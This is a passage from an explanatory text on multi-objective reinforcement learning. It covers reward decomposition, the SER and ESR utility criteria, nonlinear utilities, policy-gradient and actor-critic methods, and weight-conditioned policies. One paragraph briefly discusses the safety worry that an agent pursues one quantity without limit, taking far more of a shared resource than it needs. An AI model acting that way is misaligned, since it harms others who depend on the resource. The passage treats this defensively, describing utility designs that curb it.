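where $Q_i^\pi$ is the Q-value for goal $i$ alone. The proof relies on the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The equation holds only if every $Q_i$ describes the same policy, and a designer can easily get this wrong.

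Suppose the agent learns the values for each goal by ordinary Q-learning on that goal's reward. The food values then describe what would happen if the agent went on to pursue food alone, and the shock values what would happen if it only avoided shocks. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, by Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, shows how adding such values can fail in a small grid world that contains treasure worth 15 and gold worth 10. In the cell directly below the treasure, an agent that chooses by the sum walks into the wall instead of going up, and it stays there until the episode ends. Taking the treasure would end the episode, and with it any chance of gold. After a bump into the wall, the agent could still go for either one, so the treasure values are based on taking the treasure next and the gold values on setting off for the gold. The sum is therefore higher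 for bumping into the wall than for taking the treasure, on this move and on every later one.

Juozapaitis and colleagues correct this by settling the agent's next action first. In the new state $s'$, the agent finds the action with the highest weighted sum,

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s', a')$$

and then updates every goal's value on the assumption that it will take that action:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a^+) - Q_i(s,a)\,]$$

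They prove that an agent that stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action will learn the best overall policy and the correct values for each goal under it. Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, had earlier found something similar for an agent made up of subagents, each with its own reward. The subagents send their Q-values to a central arbitrator, which picks the action with the highest total. The whole agent learns the best policy if each subagent updates its values using the action the agent actually takes next, a method called Sarsa, but not if each subagent runs Q-learning separately.

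A well-trained itemised agent therefore chooses as the merged agent does, and no experiment on their choices under the original weights could tell them apart. But the merged agent has less information. In the table, 3 food with 8 shock and 1 food with 4 shock both score −1. If the weight on food then doubled, the itemised agent could recompute the scores as 2 and 0. The merged agent has stored −1 for both and would have to learn again which is better. (In tasks with many steps, new weights would make the itemised agent's values unreliable too.)

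Separate values also help explain an agent's choices, as with the household robot and the vase. Juozapaitis and colleagues define an explanation as the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose going left beats going right by 3 points on food and 2 on warmth, but loses by 4 on shock. The explanation is food and warmth together, because the 3 points from food alone would not outweigh the 4 lost on shock. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends the method to show when the agent expects each reward, as well as how much.

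The designer weighed food against shock, but the merged agent maximises a single number, so it appears not to have competing goals. However, it still has to predict that number from what it observes, and a neural network might do so by estimating the food and the shock separately and then combining them. A caution that Butlin and colleagues give about another indicator also applies here: a system's architecture, training and behaviour may not reveal whether it has a given property, so researchers may have to examine the information in the network's hidden layers.

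A reward vector doesn't guarantee competing goals either. A designer could split the food reward into food eaten on odd-numbered steps and food eaten on even-numbered steps, and both entries would serve the same need. A more useful test seems to be whether the agent has separate estimates for things that can conflict, and whether those estimates jointly determine what it does. An itemised agent for food and shock is designed to pass this test, though a merged agent might also develop such estimates without being designed to.

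### Is one unchanging utility function enough?

The best defence of fixed weights comes from decision theory. On a standard account, a rational agent has one utility function, and its choices change only because its circumstances or its information change. A person who wants lunch at noon and refuses a second one at one o'clock has not acquired new values. Hunger is one of the circumstances. If the designer rewards relief from hunger instead of food as such, 3 units of food will bring a starving agent a large reward and a full agent almost none, with the same weights throughout. (How far this move can go is part of a wider dispute about whether a single reward is always enough.)

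A theorem by Harsanyi supports the defence. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) restates the theorem, which applies to several people's preferences or to one individual's competing interests. The first assumption is that the ranking of uncertain prospects by each goal, and the overall ranking, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a set of conditions for consistent choice among gambles. The second is that two prospects that are equally good for every goal are equally good overall. If both hold, the overall value must be a weighted sum of the values for each goal, plus a constant, with the same weights in every state and under every policy.

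The result is harder to apply when the goals have different discount factors. Suppose food has a discount factor of 0.9 and shock has one of 0.99, and the agent faces the offer of 3 food with 4 shock. Five steps before the offer arrives, the food adds $3 \times 0.9^5 \approx 1.77$ and the shock subtracts $2 \times 0.99^5 \approx 1.90$, so the agent plans to refuse. On arrival, the food adds 3 and the shock subtracts 2, so the agent accepts. To keep to its plan, the agent would have to remember how much time had passed and give food less weight on arrival. Its reward would then depend on its history, which is what "non-Markovian" means in the paper's title. Harsanyi's theorem can also fail when the preferences rest on subjective probabilities.

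The theorem is about which choices are consistent, whereas the research on animals is about how an agent arrives at them. One could argue that a designer who fixes the weights has settled the conflict before the agent acts, much as evolution settled it for the wasp. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mining company choosing between business as usual and a riskier plan that might yield far more but leave contracts unfulfilled. With a single reward, a large enough gain offsets the contractual penalty. The harm to the company's reputation is hard to quantify, so Vamplew and colleagues suggest learning a separate policy for each of several estimates of it. The managers then weigh profit against reputation by choosing a policy, which the agent carries out.

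This is a serious objection to the merged agent. It has less force against the itemised one, because animals don't choose their starting weights either. A bee, for example, doesn't choose how unpleasant it finds heat. Brown and Birch require the balancing to be part of the process that produces the behaviour, and in an itemised agent it is. Such an agent also looks ahead, since its Q-values are estimates of future food and future shock, while the nematode reacts to the chemicals around it. But the agent's weights are fixed, whereas the nematode gives food more weight when it is hungry.

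An agent with a fixed weighted sum also has no reason to drink a moderate amount. If one sip is worth enduring the cold, so is the next, and the agent will carry on until the liquid runs out. Brown and Birch describe an experiment in which Balasko and Cabanac let thirsty rats decide how much to drink, while varying the sweetness of the liquid and the temperature of the tunnel leading to it. The rats' intake rose gradually with sweetness and warmth, presumably because each further sip was worth less to them or the cold became harder to bear.

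## What changes when the value of a goal depends on how much of it has been had?

A square root, unlike a weighted sum, can represent the thirsty rats' declining interest in each further sip. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the number of sips, minus a penalty of 0.25 per sip for the cold. Four sips give a utility of $2 - 1 = 1$, while three give 0.98 and five give 0.99, so the agent stops at four. In a warmer tunnel, where the penalty is 0.2 per sip, it stops at six.

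A utility function of this kind is *nonlinear*, meaning that it isn't a weighted sum. Unlike with a weighted sum, it matters whether the function applies to the average of many episodes, to each episode, or to each step.

### Averages, episodes and steps

Let $\mathbf{G} = \mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \dots$ be the return vector of one episode. It varies between episodes if the environment or the policy involves chance. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes.

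*Scalarised expected returns* (SER) means averaging the return vectors first and applying the utility function to the result:

$$\text{SER} = u(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}])$$

*Expected scalarised returns* (ESR) means applying the utility function to each episode's return vector and then averaging:

$$\text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{G})]$$

The third option is to apply the function to the reward vector at every step, then add up the results and average them. Mertens and colleagues call this "returns of scalarised rewards":

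$$\text{per-step utility} = \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{r}_1) + \gamma\,u(\mathbf{r}_2) + \gamma^2\,u(\mathbf{r}_3) + \dots]$$

With a weighted sum, all three give the same number. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so it makes no difference whether the weighting comes before or after the adding and averaging:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{G}] = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_2 + \dots]$$

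With a nonlinear utility function, the three criteria can favour different policies, so a designer has to choose. SER suits those who benefit from the average over many episodes, such as a mining company that supplies several resources to its customers all year round. ESR suits a patient, who goes through a course of treatment only once and gains nothing from a good average across other patients. For per-step utility, Mertens and colleagues give the example of a car's collisions, where injuries rise steeply with the force of an impact, so a series of gentle bumps does less harm than one violent crash.

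The task alone doesn't always determine whether SER is appropriate. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) illustrates SER with a commuter who wants a low average travel time over months or years. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) uses commuting as a counterexample, since a mixture of quick, pleasant trips and long, miserable ones may be worse than its average suggests. Each view fits some commuters. For an animal, the answer depends on what its body can store. Fat reserves let it average its food intake over weeks, but it can't make up for three days without water by drinking a lot on the fourth.

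### The coin toss again

The daily choice between bush and pond shows how far SER and ESR can diverge. A, at the bush, returned (10, 0); C, at the pond, returned (0, 10); and B, which divided the day between them, returned (4, 4). A coin toss between A and C returned (5, 5) on average. The utility here is the smaller of the two totals.

B returns the same amounts every day, so its utility is 4 under both criteria. Under SER, the coin toss has a utility of $\min(5, 5) = 5$ and beats B. Under ESR, its utility is 0 on both heads and tails, so the average is 0. The table compares this with a less severe function, the square root of food plus the square root of water.

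| Policy | Smaller total, SER | Smaller total, ESR | Square roots, SER | Square roots, ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or C alone | 0 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 0 | 4.47 | 3.16 |

Per-step utility fails here for both functions. If the agent picks up one unit of food or water at a time, one entry of every reward vector is 0, so the smaller entry is always 0 and all the policies tie. With square roots, ten separate units of food score $10 \times \sqrt{1} = 10$ and B scores only 8, so the agent goes back to eating all day. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper on building AI systems for people with differing values, rules out applying a nonlinear function to each step's reward for a similar reason. That rule is too strict for the car crash, where the harm does occur at one moment.

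In this example, a designer who computed the complete Pareto front of average returns would miss B, the best policy under ESR, because B is no longer on the front once coin tosses are allowed.

*AETDICE* (2026) contains a similar case, with two extreme actions and a balanced one. Its utility function, based on Nash social welfare, favours balanced outcomes. Under SER the best policy mixes the two extremes evenly, while under ESR it always takes the balanced action. An agent can't judge each action separately under SER, because the value of going to the bush depends on how often it goes to the pond.

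Rodriguez-Soto points out that there may be no best policy, even in a problem with finitely many states and actions. Suppose the utility under SER is the average amount of food if the average amount of water is strictly more than 3 units, and 0 otherwise. A policy that picks A with probability 0.69 scores 6.9, and one that picks it with probability 0.699 scores 6.99. Raising the probability closer to 0.7 always improves the score, but at exactly 0.7 the average amount of water is only 3 units and the utility falls to 0.

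### Why the agent may need a memory

Suppose an agent makes two finds each day. The first is one unit of food or one unit of water, with equal probability. The agent then returns to the same spot and chooses whether the second find will be food or water. Utility is the smaller of the day's food and water totals, and it is calculated separately for each day, so the criterion is ESR.

An agent that remembers its first find chooses the other good, so it ends every day with (1, 1) and a utility of 1. An agent that ignores its first find may always choose food, always choose water, or choose between them at random, with any probabilities. In every case, its second find matches its first on half of all days, for a utility of 0, and differs on the other half, for a utility of 1, so its average utility is 0.5.

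Under SER the agent would not need memory. A forgetful agent that chooses by flipping a fair coin collects one unit of each good on average, so its utility is 1, the same as that of the agent that remembers. With a weighted sum, it has even less reason to remember, because a second unit of food is worth as much as the first.

In a longer example from Roijers and colleagues, someone preparing grilled fish for a feast has a limited time to gather fish at the river and wood in the forest. Each attempt at fishing succeeds with probability 0.1, each attempt at gathering wood succeeds with probability 0.9, and walking between the two places takes one time step. Each fish needs two pieces of wood, so the utility is the smaller of two numbers: the number of fish, and half the number of pieces of wood, rounded down.

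Suppose the cook is still at the river with five steps left. If there are two fish in the basket, the best plan is to walk to the forest at once and try for four pieces of wood. If there are none, going to the forest would be pointless, and it's better to fish for another step or two in the hope of grilling one fish. The cook's position and the time are the same in both cases, but the best action differs. A policy that depends on position and time can do reasonably well, since it can switch from fish to wood at a set time, but one that also depends on the catch so far can do better.

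Ordinary reinforcement learning ignores past rewards for a good reason. With a single reward, the total is the past plus the future, the past is the same whatever the agent does next, and so the agent need only maximise the future. With a nonlinear utility, the agent has to maximise the left-hand side below, and splitting it up gives a different answer:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R}^- + \mathbf{R}^+)] \;\neq\; u(\mathbf{R}^-) + \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R}^+)]$$

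Here $\mathbf{R}^-$ is the total of the rewards so far and $\mathbf{R}^+$ the total still to come. Q-learning depends on such a split because its update adds the present reward to the value of the next state (a relation called the Bellman equation). Vamplew and colleagues explain that algorithms of this type may therefore need an *augmented state*, which combines the environment's state with the rewards received so far. Peng, Tian and Fain, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, derive a version of the Bellman equation that includes the time and the accumulated reward.

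Some nonlinear utility functions don't require memory. *Beyond Expected Returns* (2024), which deals with attitudes to risk, finds that a policy can ignore past rewards and still be optimal if the utility function is linear or exponential. The exponential case works because $e^{\text{past} + \text{future}} = e^{\text{past}} \times e^{\text{future}}$. Past rewards multiply every option's score by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A square root doesn't factor this way, and neither does the smaller of two totals.

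### Weights that shift under a fixed function

With $u = \sqrt{\text{food}} + \sqrt{\text{water}}$, the agent has no explicit weights, but it behaves as though it had weights that change. The *effective weight* of a goal is the amount that utility rises per unit when the agent gets slightly more of that goal. Economists call this marginal utility, and mathematically it is a partial derivative:

$$w_i(\mathbf{G}) = \frac{\partial u}{\partial G_i} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{G_i}}$$

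| Food and water in total | Effective weight on food | Effective weight on water | Food relative to water |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 9) | 1/2 | 1/6 | three times as much |
| (4, 4) | 1/4 | 1/4 | the same |
| (9, 1) | 1/6 | 1/2 | a third as much |

Every row uses the same function with different totals. The ratios apply to small amounts; a whole extra unit of food at (1, 9) is worth about two and a half times as much as a unit of water. Other functions shift the weights differently. If utility is the smaller total, the scarcer good has a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. If utility is the square of a total, the effective weight grows as the agent gets more of that good.

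A fixed function can therefore produce revaluation, the change in exchange rates that a fixed weighted sum can't. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of the food it has eaten minus half a point for each unit of shock, and it is offered 3 units of food with 1 unit of shock. If it has eaten nothing, accepting is worth $\sqrt{3} - 0.5 \approx 1.23$, so it accepts. If it has already eaten 9 units, accepting is worth $\sqrt{12} - \sqrt{9} - 0.5 \approx -0.04$, so it refuses.

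Of the two criteria, only ESR gives the agent a reason to respond to its own recent history. Under ESR, the weights depend on what the agent has now and what it expects to have at the end of the episode. An agent with (1, 9) at noon that is sure to get 8 units of food at dinner will end the day with at least (9, 9), so a snack is worth no more to it than a drink. Under SER, the weights depend on long-run averages, which one bad morning hardly changes, so the agent that tosses a coin between bush and pond has no reason to change its plans on a day when it hasn't eaten.

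Even under ESR, the way the agent values food is only partly like hunger. Without discounting, the total food eaten can only rise during an episode, and it resets to zero at the start of the next. An animal that eats a large breakfast is hungry again by evening, but for this agent a large breakfast lowers the value of food for the rest of the episode. To make hunger return, a designer would have to make the total fall over time or add the body's reserves to the state.

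Vamplew and colleagues also discuss falling weights as a response to a worry among some AI safety researchers that an agent may pursue one quantity without limit. A gatherer, for example, might take far more of a shared resource than it needs. If the agent has several goals, a designer can reduce a goal's weight as its return grows, or switch emphasis at a fixed threshold, so that the agent turns to another goal. An agent with a single goal has no other goal to turn to, and a flatter utility curve would still make more reward better than less. For this case, Vamplew and colleagues suggest a utility that falls once the total passes a target.

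### How agents learn with a nonlinear utility

*Policy gradient* methods are a natural starting point because they can use the return of a whole episode without splitting it into steps. The policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action. After an episode, the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the actions taken more likely, with larger adjustments for better results.

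*Expected Utility Policy Gradient* (EUPG), by Roijers and colleagues, adapts this to ESR. It runs as follows:

1. The agent plays one episode. At each step, the policy receives the state $s_t$, the time $t$ and the rewards so far, $\mathbf{R}^-_t$.
2. At the end, the algorithm adds the rewards before each step to those from that step onwards and applies the utility function to the sum.
3. It changes the parameters to reduce the loss
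$$L = -\sum_t u(\mathbf{R}^-_t + \mathbf{R}^+_t)\,\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf{R}^-_t, t)$$
4. It discards the episode and plays a new one with the changed policy.

In the two-finds problem, suppose the first find was food. If the agent then picks water, the utility is 1 and training makes "water after food" more likely. If it picks food, the utility is 0 and nothing changes. Over many episodes the agent learns to pick what it lacks. Without the first find as an input, the network would give the same output whether that find was food or water, and the adjustments towards food and towards water would cancel out on average.

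EUPG uses past rewards twice, as an input to the policy and in the utility function. Roijers and colleagues tested the effect of each use by training versions that lacked one or both, with 16 runs of each. In the fish-and-wood problem, the input accounted for most of the improvement. An agent that had the input but computed utility from future rewards alone learned slightly faster at first, then levelled off while EUPG slowly overtook it. The second problem was randomly generated, with 100 states, eight actions and four goals, two of which were squared in the utility function. There, including past rewards in the utility was essential. Adding them as an input hardly affected the final result and slowed learning a little, because the network had more parameters to adjust.

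EUPG's main weakness is that it gives every action in an episode the same credit. Peng, Pauwels and Baier (2025), in *Multi-Objective Utility Actor Critic with Utility Critic for Nonlinear Utility Function*, point out that this fails to separate good actions from bad. If the cook fishes well and then wastes a step in the forest, EUPG reinforces the wasted step along with the rest.

*Actor-critic* methods address this with a second network, the critic, which predicts how well the agent will do from a given situation. The agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than predicted and less likely to repeat those that turn out worse. But under ESR the critic can't just predict the average return vector, because applying the utility function to an average gives SER.

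One solution is for the critic to predict a distribution of returns. MOCAC, a method by Reymond and colleagues, divides the possible return vectors into a grid and estimates the probability of each cell. It then adds the past rewards to each cell's vector, applies the utility function, and averages the results, weighted by the estimated probabilities. *Deep Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Utility-Based Infrastructural Maintenance Optimization* (2024) applies this type of critic to maintenance planning. The difficulty is that the grid grows quickly as goals are added. With 11 values per goal, it has 121 cells for two goals and 161,051 for five.

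Peng, Pauwels and Baier avoid the grid. In their method, MOUAC, the critic receives the state together with the rewards so far, $\mathbf{R}$, and predicts a single number, the final utility:

$$v^u(s, \mathbf{R}) = \mathbb{E}[u(\mathbf{R} + \text{future rewards})]$$

After the agent plays an episode, the algorithm averages the critic's predictions over all the steps after each step and subtracts the critic's prediction for that step. If the difference is positive, it raises the probability of the action taken at that step, and if negative, it lowers it. It then moves the critic's predictions towards the utility that the episode produced.

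In the two-finds problem, an untrained agent that has just found food can expect a utility of 0.5. If it then picks water, the utility is 1, a surprise of +0.5, and "water after food" becomes more likely. If it picks food, the surprise is −0.5, and that choice becomes less likely. EUPG would have learned nothing from that second choice of food.

Peng, Pauwels and Baier report that MOUAC outperformed EUPG and MOCAC on the fish-and-wood problem and on LadderWorld. In LadderWorld, an agent moves along two parallel rails, one providing the first reward and the other the second. The agent loses some of both when it crosses between them, and utility is the smaller of the two reward totals. Both are toy problems with two goals, so it's unclear how well MOUAC would work with many goals, where the critic would have to cover a much larger range of past rewards.

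### Three workers and three toxic jobs

Each of these algorithms assumes that utility depends on one timescale. Mertens and colleagues argue that several can matter at once, and give toxic exposure as an example. A large dose can injure a worker within a day, and smaller doses can add up to harm over a month or years.

In their simulation, a company assigns three workers to three jobs every day for 30 days. A worker's dose is the toxicity of the job times one minus the worker's skill, plus some random noise, and never less than zero. Leaving out the noise, the daily doses are:

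| Worker | Skill | Dose on the job with toxicity 70 | Dose on the job with toxicity 25 | Dose on the job with toxicity 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 17.5 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 56 | 20 | 8 |

The reward vector contains the three workers' doses, each with a minus sign. An S-shaped curve converts each worker's dose into a utility between 1 (safe) and 0 (harmed), and the program adds the three utilities. Utility falls to one half at a dose of 25 for a single day and 400 for a month.

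Mertens and colleagues trained EUPG for ESR. For SER, they used a policy gradient method that applies the utility function to the critic's predicted averages, and for per-step utility, they used a neural-network form of Q-learning. To combine all three timescales, they multiplied the three utilities and used an evolutionary algorithm to search for a policy with a high product. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

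The schedules differed:

- Under ESR, the workers rotated, and each ended the month with a dose near 400, though some exceeded the daily limit at times.
- Under SER, workers 1 and 2 rotated and stayed below 400, at the expense of worker 3.
- Under per-step utility, the workers rarely rotated and mostly kept to the jobs that matched their skills.
- With all three combined, the workers rotated somewhat, but worker 3 did the most toxic job even more often than under SER.

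Mertens and colleagues conclude that the problem is too hard for everyone to stay safe, and the figures in the table support this. The jobs have a combined toxicity of 105 a day, or 3,150 a month. If all three workers received the same monthly dose $D$, then $D/0.25 + D/0.4 + D/0.8 = 3{,}150$, so $D$ would be about 406. One worker's dose can fall below that only if another's rises above it, so no schedule keeps all three under 400.

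The comparison between ESR and SER is less convincing. When every worker is near 400 units, each contributes about 0.5 to the utility, for a total of about 1.5. If worker 3 did the most toxic job all month and the others shared the rest, workers 1 and 2 would be well below 400 and the total would be about 1.9. This gap hardly depends on chance, so the second schedule is better under ESR too. EUPG apparently failed to find it, so some of the difference between the schedules comes from the algorithms rather than the criteria. Mertens and colleagues also describe the workers as safe under per-step utility, but worker 1 would receive about 525 units in a month from doing the most toxic job every day.

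Mertens and colleagues present the experiment only as a proof of concept. The coin toss between bush and pond already proves their general point that the criteria can favour different policies. The simulation also shows a risk in combining the criteria by multiplying the three utilities. Multiplication was supposed to work like a logical "and", so that a schedule would have to be acceptable on every timescale. But each utility is a sum over the workers, so a schedule can score well on all three while harming the same person every time. If utility were that of the worst-off worker instead, the monthly score would be about one half for the balanced schedule and almost 0 for the one that sacrifices worker 3.

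## How can one policy follow weights that change?

A nonlinear utility shifts an agent's priorities without explicit weights. A designer can also keep the weighted sum and change the weights, for example when fuel prices rise and a faster journey is no longer worth the cost. Natarajan and Tadepalli studied this problem, now called the *dynamic weights* setting, in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (2005). The agent knows the current weights and has to act well under them. The weights may soon change, and the setting doesn't specify why.

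The agent could learn a new policy after every change, but that wastes what it already knows. Natarajan and Tadepalli's idea was that there are infinitely many possible weightings, but a small number of policies may cover them well. Their method works as follows:

1. While the weights stay the same, the agent learns a policy for them.
2. When the weights change, it stores that policy together with its average return vector.
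3. It scores all the stored vectors under the new weights, picks the policy with the highest score, and continues learning from there.

Suppose the agent has stored A, which returns (10, 0), and C, which returns (0, 10), and the weight on food becomes 0.45. A now scores 4.5 and C scores 5.5, so the agent starts from C. With practice it may discover and store the improved compromise D, which returns (6, 6) and scores 6. If the weight on food later rises to 0.55, D still scores 6, against 5.5 for A, so the agent can reuse D without further learning.

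Natarajan and Tadepalli tested the method on network routing and on a version of the Buridan's ass problem, named for the proverbial donkey that can't decide between two piles of hay. Their agents stored values in tables, which is impractical when the input is camera images.

### One network for every weighting

In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019) replaced the store of policies with one neural network that takes the weights as an input. They called it a conditioned network, and an agent of this kind has a *weight-conditioned policy*.

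In the main experiment, the network receives two small images of the scene and the current weights. Its early layers extract features from the images, and its later layers combine those features with the weights. The network outputs a Q-vector for each action, or 18 numbers in total for six actions and three goals. Like any itemised agent, it then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum.

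The weights therefore enter the calculation twice, once inside the network and once in the final sum. Both are necessary because the weights also affect what the agent will do later. On the path between the bush and the pond, an agent that steps left with a weight of 0.9 on food will carry on to the bush, so its Q-vector for that step is (8.1, 0). With a weight of 0.1 on food, it would turn round after the step and reach the pond on the third move, so its Q-vector for the same step is (0, 4.86).

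To train the network, the agent keeps a *replay buffer*, a store of past moves. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward vector and the next state. None of these entries mentions the weights, so the agent can reuse a record to learn about any weighting. For weights $\mathbf{w}$, it first works out what it would do in the next state, then computes a target for the whole Q-vector:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a'} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a';\mathbf{w}), \qquad \mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*;\mathbf{w})$$

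This is the corrected rule for itemised agents, with the weights as an extra input. Abels and colleagues apply it to each sampled record twice, using the current weights $\mathbf{w}_t$ and a weighting $\mathbf{w}_j$ drawn at random from those the agent has met before. The training loss is the average of the two errors:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,|\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}_t} - \mathbf{Q}(s,a;\mathbf{w}_t)| + |\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}_j} - \mathbf{Q}(s,a;\mathbf{w}_j)|\,\right]$$

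The first error makes the agent adapt quickly to its present weights. The second keeps it from forgetting how to behave under old ones.

The replay buffer causes another problem because it normally discards its oldest records when full. An agent that has valued only food for a long time therefore has a buffer full of trips to the bush, and almost nothing useful to learn from if water becomes important. Abels and colleagues address this with *diverse experience replay*, which reserves half of the buffer for varied episodes. When an episode becomes too old for the ordinary half, the algorithm compares its return vector with those in the reserved half and keeps the episodes whose returns are most spread out. It keeps or discards whole episodes, because the agent can't learn much about the first move from a reward at the end if the moves in between are missing.

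### Minecart

Abels and colleagues designed Minecart to test this. A cart leaves a base surrounded by five mines, digs up two kinds of ore and returns to sell them. The reward vector contains the amount of each ore sold and the fuel used, and the weights act as prices.

The possible weightings fall into seven regions, each with its own best policy. If fuel is expensive enough, the cart should stay at the base. Otherwise it should fill up with ore at one of three mines, driving there quickly or slowly depending on the price of fuel. One mine yields both ores, and the other two yield one ore each. The mixed mine gives twice as much ore per attempt, but the cart holds only 1.5 units, so if one ore is worth much more, the cheaper ore takes up space the other could use.

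The weights changed either suddenly, with new random weights every 50,000 steps, or gradually, drifting to a random target over ten episodes and then towards another. Abels and colleagues measured *regret*, the best policy's weighted return under the current weights minus the agent's. A perfect agent has a regret of 0. The table shows average regret per episode over the last 250,000 steps, from ten runs of each method.

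| Method | Sudden, ordinary buffer | Sudden, diverse buffer | Gradual, ordinary buffer | Gradual, diverse buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned network | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.064 |
| Same, trained on current weights only | 0.316 | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.071 |
| Same, trained on random past weights only | 0.218 | 0.102 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| A separate network for each stored policy | 0.139 | 0.063 | 0.670 | 0.709 |
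| One network without the weights as input | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.319 |

The fourth method is Natarajan and Tadepalli's idea with neural networks in place of tables. After sudden changes in the weights, it eventually performed as well as the conditioned network but took longer. It failed under gradual changes because no network had time to learn accurate values for its goal weights, and the algorithm discarded good new policies in favour of old ones whose value it overestimated.

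Training on past weights mattered a lot when changes were sudden and hardly at all when they were gradual. The same was true of the diverse buffer, because under gradual changes the ordinary buffer still contains relevant experience. Abels and colleagues also tried a naive agent that learned each goal's Q-values as if it would pursue that goal alone. This is the mistake that left an agent bumping into a wall below the treasure. With sudden changes and an ordinary buffer, the naive agent's regret was 0.791, worse than any result in the table.

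These agents kept learning throughout the test, so the experiment measures how well an agent keeps up with new weights. It does not measure whether a network can handle weights it never trained on once training has ended. Later researchers kept the weight input, changed the training, and tested this more directly.

### Using what other weights have taught

The conditioned network learns about each weighting largely separately. Suppose it has found D while training with equal weights, but still predicts that C is the best it can do when the weight on food is 0.45. Under those weights D scores 6 and C only 5.5, but the update for 0.45 doesn't use the prediction for equal weights.

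In the same year as Abels and colleagues, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, fixed this with *envelope Q-learning*. In the next state, their algorithm searches over other weightings as well as actions:

$$(a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a';\mathbf{w}'), \qquad \mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*;\mathbf{w}^*)$$

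In the example, the search finds D's vector (6, 6) among the predictions for equal weights, and the update for 0.45 uses it immediately. Searching every weighting is impossible in practice, so the algorithm compares a small random sample. Yang and colleagues prove that repeatedly applying the exact version, which searches every weighting, leads to values that give the highest possible weighted score for every weighting.

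The network still has to learn a function with abrupt jumps, because a tiny change in the weights can switch the best policy. Yang and colleagues therefore train it first to predict the whole return vector, then gradually shift the emphasis to predicting the weighted score.

They tested the trained agents on randomly drawn weights. In one task the agent descends a binary tree with 64 leaves, each holding a fruit with different amounts of six nutrients, and every fruit is the best for some weighting. The envelope method fell short of the best possible score by 0.6 per cent on average, compared with 1.6 per cent for their version of the conditioned network. Both did worse on a tree with 128 leaves, but the envelope method's performance dropped less. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.* with five goals, the envelope method averaged 321 points of utility and the conditioned network 163, though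 both figures varied widely over five runs. The two methods were almost equal on Deep Sea Treasure.

In Röpke and colleagues' comparison, the envelope method did badly on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with dents, whereas Yang and colleagues used a version without them.

### Asking for a return

Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, avoid the problem of dents by giving the network a desired return vector instead of weights. The user also specifies how many steps the agent should take to obtain it. For each action, the network outputs a confidence score that the action will lead to that return in that number of steps.

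The training is surprisingly simple. Whatever return an episode produced, the actions in it are examples of how to obtain that return. If the agent happens to walk three steps left and eat 10 units of food, then, ignoring discounting, the episode provides three examples:

| Position | Return still to come | Steps left | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (10, 0) | 3 | left |
| One step left of start | (10, 0) | 2 | left |
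| Two steps left of start | (10, 0) | 1 | left |

The network learns from such examples as an image classifier learns from labelled pictures. The labels are facts about past episodes, so they don't change. In Q-learning, by contrast, the targets move as the agent's estimates improve, which can make training unstable. The agent acts randomly in the first episodes. It then collects new episodes with the partly trained network, and the algorithm prunes the data to keep a wide spread of returns.

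If a day of B is among the examples, a user can request (4, 4) and get B, which no weighted sum would select. But the user has to know what is achievable. A request for (9, 9), which no policy can meet, resembles nothing in the data, so the agent's response is unpredictable. When priorities change, someone also has to translate them into a new target.

### Recent weight-conditioned policies

Several recent methods again take the weights as input but use a different learning algorithm, *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). PPO is an actor-critic method that limits how much the policy changes at each update. In the multi-objective version, MOPPO, the actor and the critic both receive the weights, and the critic predicts the return on each goal separately. Each training episode typically uses new random weights.

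Suppose an action brings 2 more units of food than the critic predicted and 3 fewer units of water. With weights of 0.8 on food and 0.2 on water, the total surprise is $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1$, so the algorithm makes the action more likely. With the weights reversed, the total is −2, so the algorithm makes the action less likely under those weights.

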